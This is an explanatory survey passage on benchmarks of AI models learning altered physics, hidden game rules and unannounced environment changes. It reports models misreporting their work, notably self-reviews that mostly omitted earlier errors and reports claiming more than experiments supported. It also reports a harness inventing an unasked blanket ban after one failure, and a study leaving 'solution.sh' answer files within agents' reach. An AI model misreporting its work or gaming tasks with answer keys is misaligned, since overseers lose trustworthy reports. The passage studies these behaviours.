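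Zhang ran five trials per world with each of three models, all of which newer ones have since replaced. These are the numbers of trials they passed:

| | F = mv | Aristotle | Decay World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 15 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The models failed in the F = mv world for very different reasons. Opus 4.7 found the right rules every time but twice lost or distorted one when restating them. GPT-5.5 got the physics right at every stage in all five trials, and failed three only because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. Unlike these two, Gemini 3.1 Pro reverted to the ordinary law, F = ma, in which force sets acceleration. It did this in four of its five trials, even though the descriptions contradict that law.

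Yet three of those four trials passed the prediction stage. Zhang counted 45 numerical predictions by the three models in this world, and none reverted to the ratios of ordinary physics. In one scenario, a block moves under a steady push for 20 seconds instead of 10. It goes twice as far if F = mv, and four times as far if F = ma and it starts from rest. A model that had gone back to F = ma completely should have predicted four times the distance.

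Gemini may have kept F = ma and added some hidden resistance. In ordinary physics, strong resistance also makes a pushed object settle at a steady speed and stop soon after the push ends, so this theory could give the right predictions. The theory fails Zhang's criteria because one of the descriptions has the block behaving the same way in open space, where it touches nothing. If this is what happened, Gemini's explanation reverted to ordinary physics while its predictions still fit the changed rules.

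Some of the failures in the Aristotelian world are less convincing as evidence of reversion. In one trial, Opus 4.7 passed the first two stages and then predicted that a feather in an airless chamber would fall straight down. The expected answer was Aristotle's view that such a chamber can't exist. None of the 12 descriptions mentions an airless space, so a model that reasoned only from them would have little reason to give that answer. Other failures fit reversion better. Gemini brought in Newtonian ideas at the first stage in four of its five trials, and in two of them it predicted that an arrow would drop as soon as it left the bow, although one description has an arrow flying on for many paces.

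### Right direction, wrong ratio

No trial in Decay World passed, but 37 of the 60 numerical predictions were right. The other 23 had the right direction but the wrong ratio. Zhang found that models typically got the ratio wrong by assuming that the decaying quantity was energy and then calculating the measured quantity from it.

One of the scenarios has a flywheel that starts at 200 radians per second. After 100 seconds, the rule gives

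200 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 73 radians per second.

Suppose instead that a model lets the wheel's energy shrink by 1% a second. The energy of a spinning wheel is proportional to the square of its rate of rotation, so the rate is proportional to the square root of the energy. After 100 seconds, the model would predict

200 × √(0.99¹⁰⁰) = 200 × 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 121 radians per second.

The wheel slows down in both calculations, but far too little in the second. In ordinary physics, without friction, it would keep turning at 200. This model would have used the strange decay but applied it through a familiar formula, reverting only partly to ordinary physics. The descriptions rule out its answer. In one of them, a spinning top slows from 100 to 60.5 radians per second in 50 seconds, whereas losing 1% of its energy a second would leave it at about 78.

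Getting the direction right is less impressive than it sounds, because everything in this world shrinks. The wrong ratios may not all come from ordinary physics. In eight of the 15 trials, the model failed to find the full rule at the first stage, in four of them because it didn't recognise that one rate applied to everything. The descriptions show that the orbit shrinks but not how fast, so a model without a general rate has to get the orbit's rate from somewhere else.

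The all-or-nothing pass mark also makes the result look worse than the predictions were. If each numerical prediction has a 62% chance of being right, independently of the others, all four in a trial will be right only about 15% of the time. About two trials in 15 would pass the prediction stage, and one did, though it had already failed the earlier stages. With only five trials per model, the differences between the models are weak evidence, as Zhang acknowledges. Three passes for Opus 4.7 and two for GPT-5.5 in the F = mv world don't show that either is better.

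### Banned words and unreliable judges

Zhang bans certain words at the first stage so that models can't just recite textbook physics. The list for Decay World has more than 20 words, including "energy", "force" and "friction". A model fails if it uses one of them, even to say that there is no friction. The ban makes reciting harder, but a model whose physics is correct can fail because of its vocabulary.

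Checking answers for banned words was unexpectedly hard for the judges. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, judged every answer, and a person settled the cases where they disagreed. In Decay World, they disagreed on 18 verdicts about content. Zhang found that the OpenAI judge had made a mistake in 16 of them, either reporting a banned word that wasn't in the answer or flagging a word that wasn't on the list. Its verdict still matched the person's in six of the 18 cases, so at least four of its verdicts were right for a bad reason.

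Neither judge was better overall. In the first round of trials that a person checked in each world, the person sided with the judges this often:

| | Disagreements | Anthropic judge right | OpenAI judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Aristotle | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| Decay World | 18 | 12 | 6 |

Relying on either judge alone would have produced many wrong verdicts in at least one world. Any mistakes both judges made would have been missed, because the person only looked at disagreements. Each judge also came from the same company as one of the models being tested, and Zhang didn't measure whether this affected the verdicts.

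The judge in NewtonBench had an easier task: deciding whether two formulas were equivalent, ignoring the values of constants. On a sample of 120 pairs, it agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time. Chen and colleagues accepted an answer if either a mathematics program or a language model found it equivalent to the true formula. This avoids rejecting some correct answers, but it also accepts any wrong answer that the language model approves.

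Scoring an explanation is more open to interpretation, and Wiemann and colleagues used one Claude model as the judge. They knew it might favour another Claude model, but point out that it scored GPT-5.5's explanations above Opus 4.7's at three of the four experiment budgets. This is some reassurance but doesn't rule out a smaller bias. The written scoring guide probably helps too, though Qwen3.5's low score for its inverse-square force suggests that a guide can lead a judge to mark down a good answer.

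Asking the models isn't a good substitute. One question in Zhang's review stage is how much ordinary physics influenced the model's predictions, which is close to asking whether it reverted to ordinary physics. Across the three worlds, 30 trials contained a mistake in the first three stages, and in 22 of them the model reported no earlier error. Some of these mistakes breached criteria the model had never seen, so it could hardly have reported them. But it could have found a wrong ratio for the top or the flywheel by checking its answer against the descriptions.

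## Learning unfamiliar games from feedback

In the physics tests, the model is told to look for a law. Some games give the player neither the rules nor the goal, so it has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning.

### Hidden rules in familiar games

In an early study, *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) had models read transcripts of games rather than play them. They wrote the transcripts for versions of chess, poker, dice and blackjack that mixed ordinary rules with invented ones. For example, a chess piece might slide any number of squares in a straight line and then shift one square diagonally, or a three-card straight flush might automatically win in blackjack. The models had to work out the rules from a short stretch of play.

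Most models got more than 90% of the ordinary rules right but did worse on the invented ones, especially the models trained to reason at length. On one chess rule, models without this training, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were right 55% to 65% of the time, while the reasoning models were right less than 25% of the time.

Jin and colleagues think long reasoning gives mistakes more chances to build up. They picture a model that repeatedly asks itself a smaller question, answers it, and adjusts its belief about the rule. If eₖ is the error in that belief after step k, then

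eₖ = (1 − γα) eₖ₋₁ − γε

where α is how relevant the question is, from −1 to 1, γ is how far the model moves its belief, and ε is random error in its answer. Suppose γ is 0.5. Leaving the random error aside, a fully relevant question halves the existing error, an irrelevant one (α = 0) leaves it as it was, and a misleading one with α = −0.5 makes it a quarter larger.

They conclude that there is a best number of steps, after which more reasoning makes the answer worse. But if every step has the same γ and is equally relevant and equally noisy on average, the expected squared error in this equation either keeps falling or keeps rising as steps are added. For it to fall and then rise, later steps have to be worse than earlier ones, perhaps because the model has run out of good questions.

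The comparison was also uneven because three of the four reasoning models were fairly small. That may explain part of the gap, though the fourth, OpenAI's o3, did badly too. GPT-4o judged all the answers, including its own. A rule that fitted every move in the transcript could still count as wrong if it wasn't the one the researchers intended. All eight models are now old, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, mostly did better at finding hidden rules when it reasoned for longer.

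### Games without instructions

Astra's results come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. In each game, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has up to seven actions. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win, but not what the actions do or what counts as winning.

The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real things, and are meant not to resemble existing games. They rely only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, collide, fall and bounce. Each game's first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

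An agent's score on a level is found by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the agent's own number and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. Later levels count for more, so an agent that matches the baseline on the first of five levels and gets no further scores 1/15, or about 7%, for that game.

At release, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. Because slow success earns so little, the models may have been more capable than these scores suggest. Ten people tried each game, and the designers could keep it if at least two finished, so the foundation's statement that humans can solve every game doesn't mean that most people can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on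 the 25 public games.

In May, the foundation reviewed 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures. Most often, the models identified what an action did but did not work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should turn the container the right way before dipping it to copy a target pattern.

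The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a key-matching game for Breakout, in which the player knocks out bricks with a bat and ball. Models inferred how a whole game worked from a slight visual resemblance, then wasted actions testing that theory.

The third failure was winning a level while misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus 4.7 cleared the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real mechanism, which involved pushing and matching shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept to its theory and never recovered. A researcher who had seen only the first level would have thought the model understood the game.

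(GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in its official runs, so the analysis of its mistakes relies on separate runs that asked it to explain itself.)

### Keeping the agent's reasoning

OpenAI found that the official harness caused part of the trouble. After every action, it discarded the model's private reasoning but kept its past moves and brief notes, so the model had to interpret the game afresh on each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

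Losing its reasoning after each move may explain some of a model's earlier failures. For example, according to the May analysis, GPT-5.5 named the right idea in one game but then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. This explanation is a guess, because OpenAI tested only GPT-5.6 Sol in this comparison.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's reply, which was that a standard set-up without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. The foundation has since begun to use two harnesses. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the Provider Adapter uses the developer's own system for preserving reasoning and shortening long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these percentages for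 Astra on 55 games that the foundation doesn't publish:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. So most of what Astra lacked in the Standard harness was memory. It could evidently discover the rules, but it lost track of them or of its plans for using them.

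This explanation also fits an odd result in the Standard harness, where Astra did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. With no private reasoning, it probably reasoned in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that reasoning would have been private and therefore lost.

The harness doesn't account for all of the progress, however. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July and Astra scored 62.7% in September. Many news reports greatly exaggerated the improvement by comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from the other harness.

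Astra's notes show what it had worked out. For each game, it invented a shorthand that mixed algebra and code. In one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" was a plan to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in order. Another line listed the coordinates to click to rotate or lengthen something. Such notes help researchers tell whether an agent missed a rule or found it but applied it badly. This is harder to tell in the runs with the Adapter, where Astra did best, because the reasoning the Adapter preserves is hidden from the foundation as well.

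Astra also needed less experience than people did. At maximum effort in the Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

By November, several other models had reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, but doesn't give the harness for each. Many smaller models still score far lower, such as Claude Haiku 5.5, from October, at 2.8%.

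### Games with perverse rules

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 20 text games whose hidden rules are either unfamiliar or the opposite of what people expect. In one game, a player who wants a promotion should steal a colleague's lunch, because working hard doesn't help. The agent knows its goal and which actions it can take. It plays each game five times, or ten if the game is especially hard, and can use what it learned in earlier rounds.

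Ten of the games stay the same every time, so the player can build up a map or a list of recipes. In Dungeon, it has to remember where the keys and hazards are, and in GemForge, which ingredients combine into valuable gems. In the other ten, the rules stay the same but the situation changes. In Poisoner, the player learns a king's tastes from the dishes he accepts or refuses, then applies them to a new menu. In Plague, it has to spot people who carry a disease without symptoms, and in Butterfly, it works out laws of inheritance.

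The changing games show whether an agent has learned why an action worked or only that it worked. In one run of Poisoner, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet in three of the rounds, although the king had both accepted and refused dishes in that position. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted and worked out that sourness made no difference.

Scores run up to about 100, the best known or estimated result for a game. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average peak score, 80.1, of the 11 models that played in the same harness. The best human players reached 84.3. This comparison favours people, although Li and colleagues treat it as a human lead. They picked the best of 21 to 30 students separately for each game, so the 84.3 probably combines the results of many different people. The average student peaked at 43.6. Across all rounds, rather than just the best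 one, Opus 5.5 averaged 61.0 and the top players 53.5.

The harness also affected scores here. Opus 5, an earlier model, scored 74.5 in the shared harness and 81.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness.

Li and colleagues also tested how an agent should remember earlier rounds. They compared an agent that rereads complete records of its past games with several that boil them down to lessons or instructions. These are the average peak scores:

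| What the agent keeps between rounds | Kimi K3 | Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 | 53.4 | 48.7 |
| Complete records | 63.3 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| Lessons from each round | 61.6 | 64.8 | 53.5 |
| A revised prompt and a small program | 62.4 | 66.1 | 47.5 |
| A bank of reasoning lessons | 59.9 | 60.2 | 51.9 |
| Workflows from successful rounds | 56.1 | 50.7 | 47.0 |

Complete records gave the highest peak score only with Kimi K3, and by less than a point. But averaged over the three models, agents with complete records had the highest scores across all rounds and improved the most from the early rounds to the late ones. Complete records therefore have an advantage, but a smaller one than Li and colleagues' summary of their findings suggests.

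One run of GemForge shows how a summary can do harm. Opus 5 tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag. The system that revises the model's prompt then added a rule against fusing any gems at that level or the next, which ruled out combinations the model had never tried. The model's score stopped rising. An agent with the complete record would at least have seen that the rule rested on a single failure.

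### Finding a rule and using it

In a game called Haunted Inn, Opus 5 had learned which guests must not stay next to each other and which must avoid certain rooms. But it gave each guest the first safe room it found, which left no safe room for the last guest. In the next round, it kept rooms free for the guests with the fewest options. Its score alone would not have shown that it first failed because it lacked a plan, even though it knew the rules.

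More often, agents seem to fail because they don't find the rules. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games with hidden rules and hidden goals. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of them, but it won 69 when given a short description of each game's rules and goal, with no advice on strategy. This comparison makes up for the lack of a comprehension check when rules are hidden, because an agent that fails a game but wins it once told the rules must have failed to find them.

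These results are roughly the reverse of those from the early base-9 tests, in which GPT-4 knew the rule but couldn't apply it reliably. The strongest model in the main comparison, Opus 5, won 50 of the 70 games without help. Moving Kimi K3 or Gemini into a more elaborate harness didn't improve their results on the hardest games. Battleday and colleagues' basic harness already preserved the models' reasoning, which suggests that lost memory, rather than a lack of tools, held models back on ARC-AGI-3.

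A better harness can still help if it makes the agent test its beliefs. In Schema, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, the agent writes its theory of the game as a program that predicts what it will see after each action. It then goes through four stages, in whatever order it likes:

1. It writes or revises the program.
2. The harness replays every past action and reports each prediction that doesn't match what happened.
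3. The agent searches inside the program for a series of actions that reaches its goal, which uses up no moves in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

Schema raised Claude Fable 5's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 58.7% in Claude Code to 99.2%. GPT-6 Astra at medium effort won 19 of the 21 public games in DiG-bench with Schema and 11 without it. Public games are weaker evidence than private ones, since a model or a harness's designers may have seen them before. The comparison between harnesses is more reliable because the model was the same in both.

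Zeng and colleagues also removed one part of Schema at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest public games. The full system scored 72.9%. The score fell to 58.8% when the agent described its theory in prose instead of a program, to 62.3% without the replay of past actions, and to 59.2% without the search for a plan. It fell the most, to 52.4%, when the agent could continue with its plan after a wrong prediction.

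In one level, for example, the agent had to reach a goal before its energy ran out, using refuelling stations that each worked only once. The version that didn't stop at wrong predictions assumed it could reuse them. Schema would have stopped it at its first wrong prediction, but it continued for 42 more actions, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

The replay makes it harder for an agent to keep a familiar assumption by ignoring contrary evidence, but it only covers what the agent has already seen. In the physics tests, the run that missed a slowly switching force because its experiments were too short would have passed a replay of those experiments. Even with a correct program, an agent still needs to plan. In another level, an agent without the search tool had a program that matched all 252 recorded moves, but it took 233 actions where the full system took 65.

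*Memento 3* (2026) describes a similar agent that keeps a rulebook in ordinary language next to its program. The program has to reproduce every cell of every recorded screen before the agent may plan with it. The rulebook also lists the agent's unsettled questions. Such a list might have helped in GemForge, where an agent treated one failed fusion as a general ban.

### New rules and contrary rules

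The key-matching game has no ordinary version, so GPT-5.5 was not reverting to a default when it mistook the game for Breakout, though the error looks similar. It substituted a game it already knew. A model can revert when the changed rule is that hard work doesn't earn promotion, because that rule contradicts something the model already believes about offices.

A rule that contradicts common sense can be harder for an agent to learn than one that is merely new, because the agent's knowledge steers it away from the evidence. Suppose an office game offers ten actions, and only stealing lunch leads to promotion. An agent that knows nothing about offices and tries the actions in random order will find the right one after 5.5 attempts on average. An agent that starts with the most sensible action may not try stealing lunch until its tenth attempt.

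This makes varied exploration especially valuable. Li and colleagues found that, in the games that stay the same, the best human players repeated less of their previous round than agents running on Opus 5. After a worse round, people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases, and the agents did so in 52 of 238. The numbers are small and the human players were the top three in each game, so these results don't show that people in general explore better.

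Developers train models to behave decently, so an agent might avoid stealing lunches even if it has inferred that theft would probably work. A low score could therefore also result from that training rather than from a failure to learn.

The ARC-AGI-3 results measure how well models learn new rules. Its designers removed nearly everything that a rule could contradict, but kept the basic facts that objects persist and collide. A model that scores 100% has shown it can learn unfamiliar rules quickly, but it might still struggle in a game where objects vanish when nothing touches them. DiG-bench has at least one rule that contradicts a familiar one. Knaves always lie in ordinary knights-and-knaves puzzles, but in one DiG-bench game they tell the truth when knights outnumber them. Li and colleagues include both kinds of rule but don't separate them in their overall scores.

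As with altered physical laws, a direct comparison would need the same game with ordinary names, with meaningless names, and with names that fit the rule. The third version is needed because meaningful names can make a game harder even when they contradict nothing. In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) rewrote abstract puzzles as stories, for example by turning the points of a network into patients who might infect each other. The underlying puzzles were identical, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell by 3 to 7 points, depending on the difficulty.

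The benchmark has 474 games, in which the model knows the rules and has to find something hidden by asking questions. In the simplest example, it has to identify a number from 1 to 4 by asking whether it is odd and whether it is greater than 2. In one condition, called counterfactual revision, the game gives a false answer to the model's second question and corrects it on the next turn. The model has to revise what it learned from that answer, but the rules never change, so this isn't a counterfactual world despite the name.

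All four models that Fan and colleagues tested in this way did worse:

| | Normal success rate (%) | With one corrected answer (%) | Average turns when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2 | 57.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2 | 36.7 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7 | 36.0 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5 | 40.2 | 13.6 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that models often fail to update their reasoning when the evidence changes. That may be right, but the models that normally took the fewest turns also lost the most. A model that asks few questions depends more on each answer, so a false one should do more damage. If the correction comes with the reply to the third question, a model that submits its solution after two would fail without having had a chance to update its reasoning.

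## Noticing an altered world without being told

In the tests so far, the agent has at least known there was something to find, such as a physical law or a way to win. Outside a benchmark, nobody tells the agent that the rules have changed. If a software update changes what a command does, an agent that relies on the command has to notice the change by itself while working on something else.

A warning matters a lot because such changes are rare. As in the pill example, an agent that is almost sure the usual rules hold needs several surprises before it should change its mind, while one that has been warned may need only one. An unwarned agent can therefore reasonably carry on after a single anomaly, unless checking again takes almost no effort.

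### A room with no task

LongChang, a simulated room of balls and boxes built by Yang and colleagues, gives the model no warning about changed rules and no task. The prompt contains the instruction "Explore freely and report what you learn" and a list of available actions. The model can push, throw, hold and move objects, wait, and design its own tools, such as a pendulum. It has up to 100 turns and can stop at any time.

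One of the 15 scenes has ordinary physics, and each of the other 14 has one altered law. In one scene, balls swap colours when they touch. In another, gravity strengthens and weakens by 30% over a six-second cycle. Some laws can be detected only with the right experiment. A model that always pushes gently won't trigger a braking force that acts only above a certain speed, and two collisions between the red and blue balls won't reveal that every third collision throws them into the air.

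To count as a discovery, a report must give the correct law, including which objects it applies to and what triggers it. The model's recorded experiments must also support everything the report claims, at the level of certainty it claims. Requiring both rules out lucky guesses, which lack the evidence, and cautious reports of ordinary observations, which don't give the law.

Each of the 12 models explored each scene three times, which makes 42 runs per model in the altered scenes. These are the results for seven of them:

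| | Correct law (%) | Claims supported (%) | Both (%) | Average turns | Ordinary-scene reports rejected, of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0 | 97.6 | 16.7 | 39.3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 | 85.8 | 0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 42.3 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 91.6 | 3 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 83.9 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 38.1 | 0 | 36.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 | 19.0 | 0 | 10.9 | 0 |

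GPT-6 Astra made supported discoveries in 16.7% of its runs, and the other 11 models made none. Opus 5 gave the correct law seven times, only one fewer than Astra, but it never passed the second check, so none of those answers counted as supported discoveries.

Opus 5 may have claimed more than it had shown. It used twice as many turns as Astra, so it probably had more to report, and a single unsupported claim fails a whole report. Another possible cause is bias in the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which comes from the same company as Astra. It judged every report, and no person checked its verdicts. The two OpenAI models had the highest scores for supported claims. They may have written more carefully, but Yang and colleagues didn't test the judge for bias, so the scores for correct laws are probably the fairer comparison.

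The ordinary scene tests whether a model thinks the world is altered when it isn't. The judge rejected 36.1% of reports from this scene, either for claiming an altered law or for explaining ordinary physics without enough evidence. DeepSeek-Flash, for example, pushed a ball equally hard in two places, saw it roll further on a decorative grey tile and concluded that the tile had less friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so its starting speed could explain the difference. The judge rejected all three of Kimi K3's reports from this scene, which makes the one law it correctly identified less impressive. It rejected none of Opus 5's, so Opus 5 doesn't seem to have found its seven laws by claiming that every scene was altered.

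### Following up an odd motion

In Scene 15, a constant force drives the red ball north. Pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for ten seconds. This law is hard to find because pushing things is the obvious way to investigate them. A model that pushes something every few seconds keeps the force switched off and sees a room with ordinary physics.

In one run, Astra was holding the blue ball for a collision test when the red ball started to move by itself. Astra put off the test and measured how long the red ball took to start again after a push. It then pushed the blue ball to see whether that also restarted the delay. It did, and Astra worked out the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart in the same scene but went on with the tests it had planned and never came back to the restart.

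Astra also made mistakes in this scene. In one successful exploration, it saw the red ball stop after a push and concluded that no lasting force was acting on the ball. It revised this conclusion when the ball started moving again. It could do so only because it had kept observing the ball after reaching an explanation.

An agent that notices something odd may still have to choose between several laws that could explain it. In the colour-swapping scene, a red ball turned blue and a blue ball turned red when they collided, and both changed back at the next collision. Either the balls exchange colours, or each ball flips between red and blue whenever it is hit. Astra tested this by colliding two red balls, which should both stay red if balls exchange colours and both turn blue if they flip. Both stayed red, which fits the exchange explanation.

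Astra often stopped before running such a test. In the scene where red balls attract each other, one of its reports established that the balls Astra had tried attract each other, but not how the force depends on distance or whether it applies to other red balls. The report passed the evidence check but failed the other check.

### Noticing or inferring

Yang and colleagues varied the conditions to find out what was limiting Astra. In one version, they told Astra to look for rules beyond ordinary physics, warned that there might not be any, and gave it a clue about the scene. Its discovery rate rose from 16.7% (7 discoveries) to 28.6% (12 discoveries), and it needed fewer turns. The difference is small enough that some of it may be due to chance.

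Even with the task, the warning and the clue, Astra gave the correct law in only 31% of runs. In most of the other runs, it seems to have been unable to work out the complete law, or to have stopped before it did. A failure to suspect anything can't be the main explanation, because Astra had been warned that there might be something to find and given a hint about what it was.

Astra's discovery rate did not improve when Yang and colleagues raised the limit from 100 turns to 500. It still stopped after about 40 turns, and its rate was 14.3%, compared with 16.7% in matched runs with the lower limit. Its rate fell to 4.8%, or two discoveries, when it could not build tools. In Scene 15, one such tool was a weighing platform that Astra built to compare the balls, adding walls when the red ball drifted off.

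Astra's low score is striking because the same model scored nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that kept its reasoning. Those games also hide their rules, but a player knows the goal is to win and can tell when it has finished a level. In LongChang, a model gets no signal that its explanation is incomplete. The scoring is also strict, since a model fails if it reports the force in Scene 15 but misses the ten-second pause.

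Yang and colleagues used Astra's mistake about the red ball to design three harder scenes. In one, the red and blue balls repel each other, and any push or throw pauses the repulsion. Astra did not find the complete law in any of the three scenes, though in one exploration it identified the repulsion and missed only the pause.

### Solutions in plain sight

LongChang's explorers have no other task, whereas an agent with a job has less reason to look into something odd, even when doing so would help. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) tested this by leaving the complete solution to a task where the agent was likely to come across it. The task's rules stayed the same, so the experiment tests only noticing.

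They used three existing benchmarks. Terminal-Bench consists of tasks on a computer's command line, SWE-Bench Verified of bugs to fix in real software, and AppWorld of everyday chores in simulated apps. In the first two, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder, usually called "solution.sh". In AppWorld, it was a command, and the help text described it as returning the complete solution to the task. These are the ranges across three models:

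| | Runs in which the agent saw the solution (%) | Runs in which it opened or used it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81 | 37–50 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98 | 6–17 |
| AppWorld | over 90 | under 7 |

A model counts as having seen the solution if the solution's name or description appeared in a command's output, perhaps only as one line in a list of files. By this measure, gpt-oss-120b saw the AppWorld command in 97.5% of runs but used it in only 0.5%, even though it failed more than half of the tasks.

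Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents lack curiosity about their surroundings. But perhaps the agents were avoiding cheating, since a file called "solution.sh" looks like an answer key left behind by accident, and a well-behaved agent might leave it alone.

To check, Engländer and colleagues had another model read what two of the agents wrote after seeing a solution they didn't use. It found that the agent suspected a trap in none of these runs and preferred its own approach in at most 4.9% of them, depending on the model and benchmark. The agents usually didn't mention the solution. gpt-oss-120b left half of its unused solutions unmentioned on Terminal-Bench and nearly all of them on SWE-Bench. In most of the rest, the agent mentioned the solution and moved on.

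The file's name made no difference either. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b opened the file in 37.1% of runs when it was called "solution.sh" and in 37.5% when it was called "README.md", a standard name for a file of instructions. If the agent had been avoiding the file because using a solution seemed like cheating, it should have opened "README.md" much more often. Longer reasoning also made the agent more likely to use a solution it had seen, which it did 46% of the time at high effort and 18% at low effort. When Engländer and colleagues interrupted the agent as it saw the file and asked whether anything it had observed might be relevant, use rose from 37% to 53%.

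When told to run the file, the agent did so in 95% of runs. This shows that it could use the solution, but it doesn't count against the cheating explanation, because following an instruction isn't cheating.

Scruples could still explain some of the agents' failures to use the solution. The categories for their reasoning didn't include thinking it would be dishonest to look, and training may have taught the models to pass over answer keys without mentioning them. Scruples would fit the results on AppWorld, where the label was most explicit and the agents used the solution least. On Terminal-Bench, inattention seems the better explanation for most runs.

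Inattention may be the wrong word if it suggests that the agent couldn't have registered the file. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave models 64 written radiology cases that each contained a lung nodule and a more urgent problem, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models almost always reported the urgent problem when asked for all significant findings, so they were able to pick it out. But when they were asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent problem in only 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53%.

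The harness can narrow an agent's attention too. On SWE-Bench, adding a file-editing tool to the basic command line improved results but made the agents less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with an editor start editing before they have looked around. All the models in this study are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### When the usual method breaks

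A command that stops working is harder for an agent to ignore than a file it doesn't need. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, took command-line tasks that a model had solved and changed something the solution relied on, without telling the agent. For example, a folder the agent would normally write to might become read-only. The task stayed the same and remained solvable, and looking into the change couldn't count as cheating.

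On the main set of 140 tasks, the average success rate of seven models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. When the prompt disclosed the change but gave no advice on handling it, the models recovered 71.7% of what they had lost. Disclosure both alerts the models to the change and spares them the work of finding out what is wrong, so the recovery doesn't necessarily mean that they usually failed to notice the change.

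Singh and colleagues therefore had a model read the agents' records and mark how far each run got:

| | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something had changed (%) | 80.6 | 80.0 |
| Diagnosed the change (%) | 78.5 | 55.3 |
| Revised its approach (%) | 77.5 | 47.1 |

GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 noticed the change equally often. Once GPT-5.5 had noticed, it nearly always worked out the cause, so most of its remaining failures were failures to notice. Grok 4.20 had more runs where it noticed the change but didn't find the cause than runs where it didn't notice. The weaker models also tended to repeat the approach that had just failed. The comparison may favor GPT-5.5, because the model that marked the records was based on it and the tasks were limited to ones it could solve.

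A change that worsens results without causing an error is easier to miss. In *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026), an agent makes a long series of decisions, such as how to schedule production, about cases described by eight numbers, only three of which matter. Partway through, one of the three stops mattering and one of the other five replaces it, while the effect of another of the original three reverses. The agent can run experiments at any time, and its payoffs drop if it keeps following the old rule.

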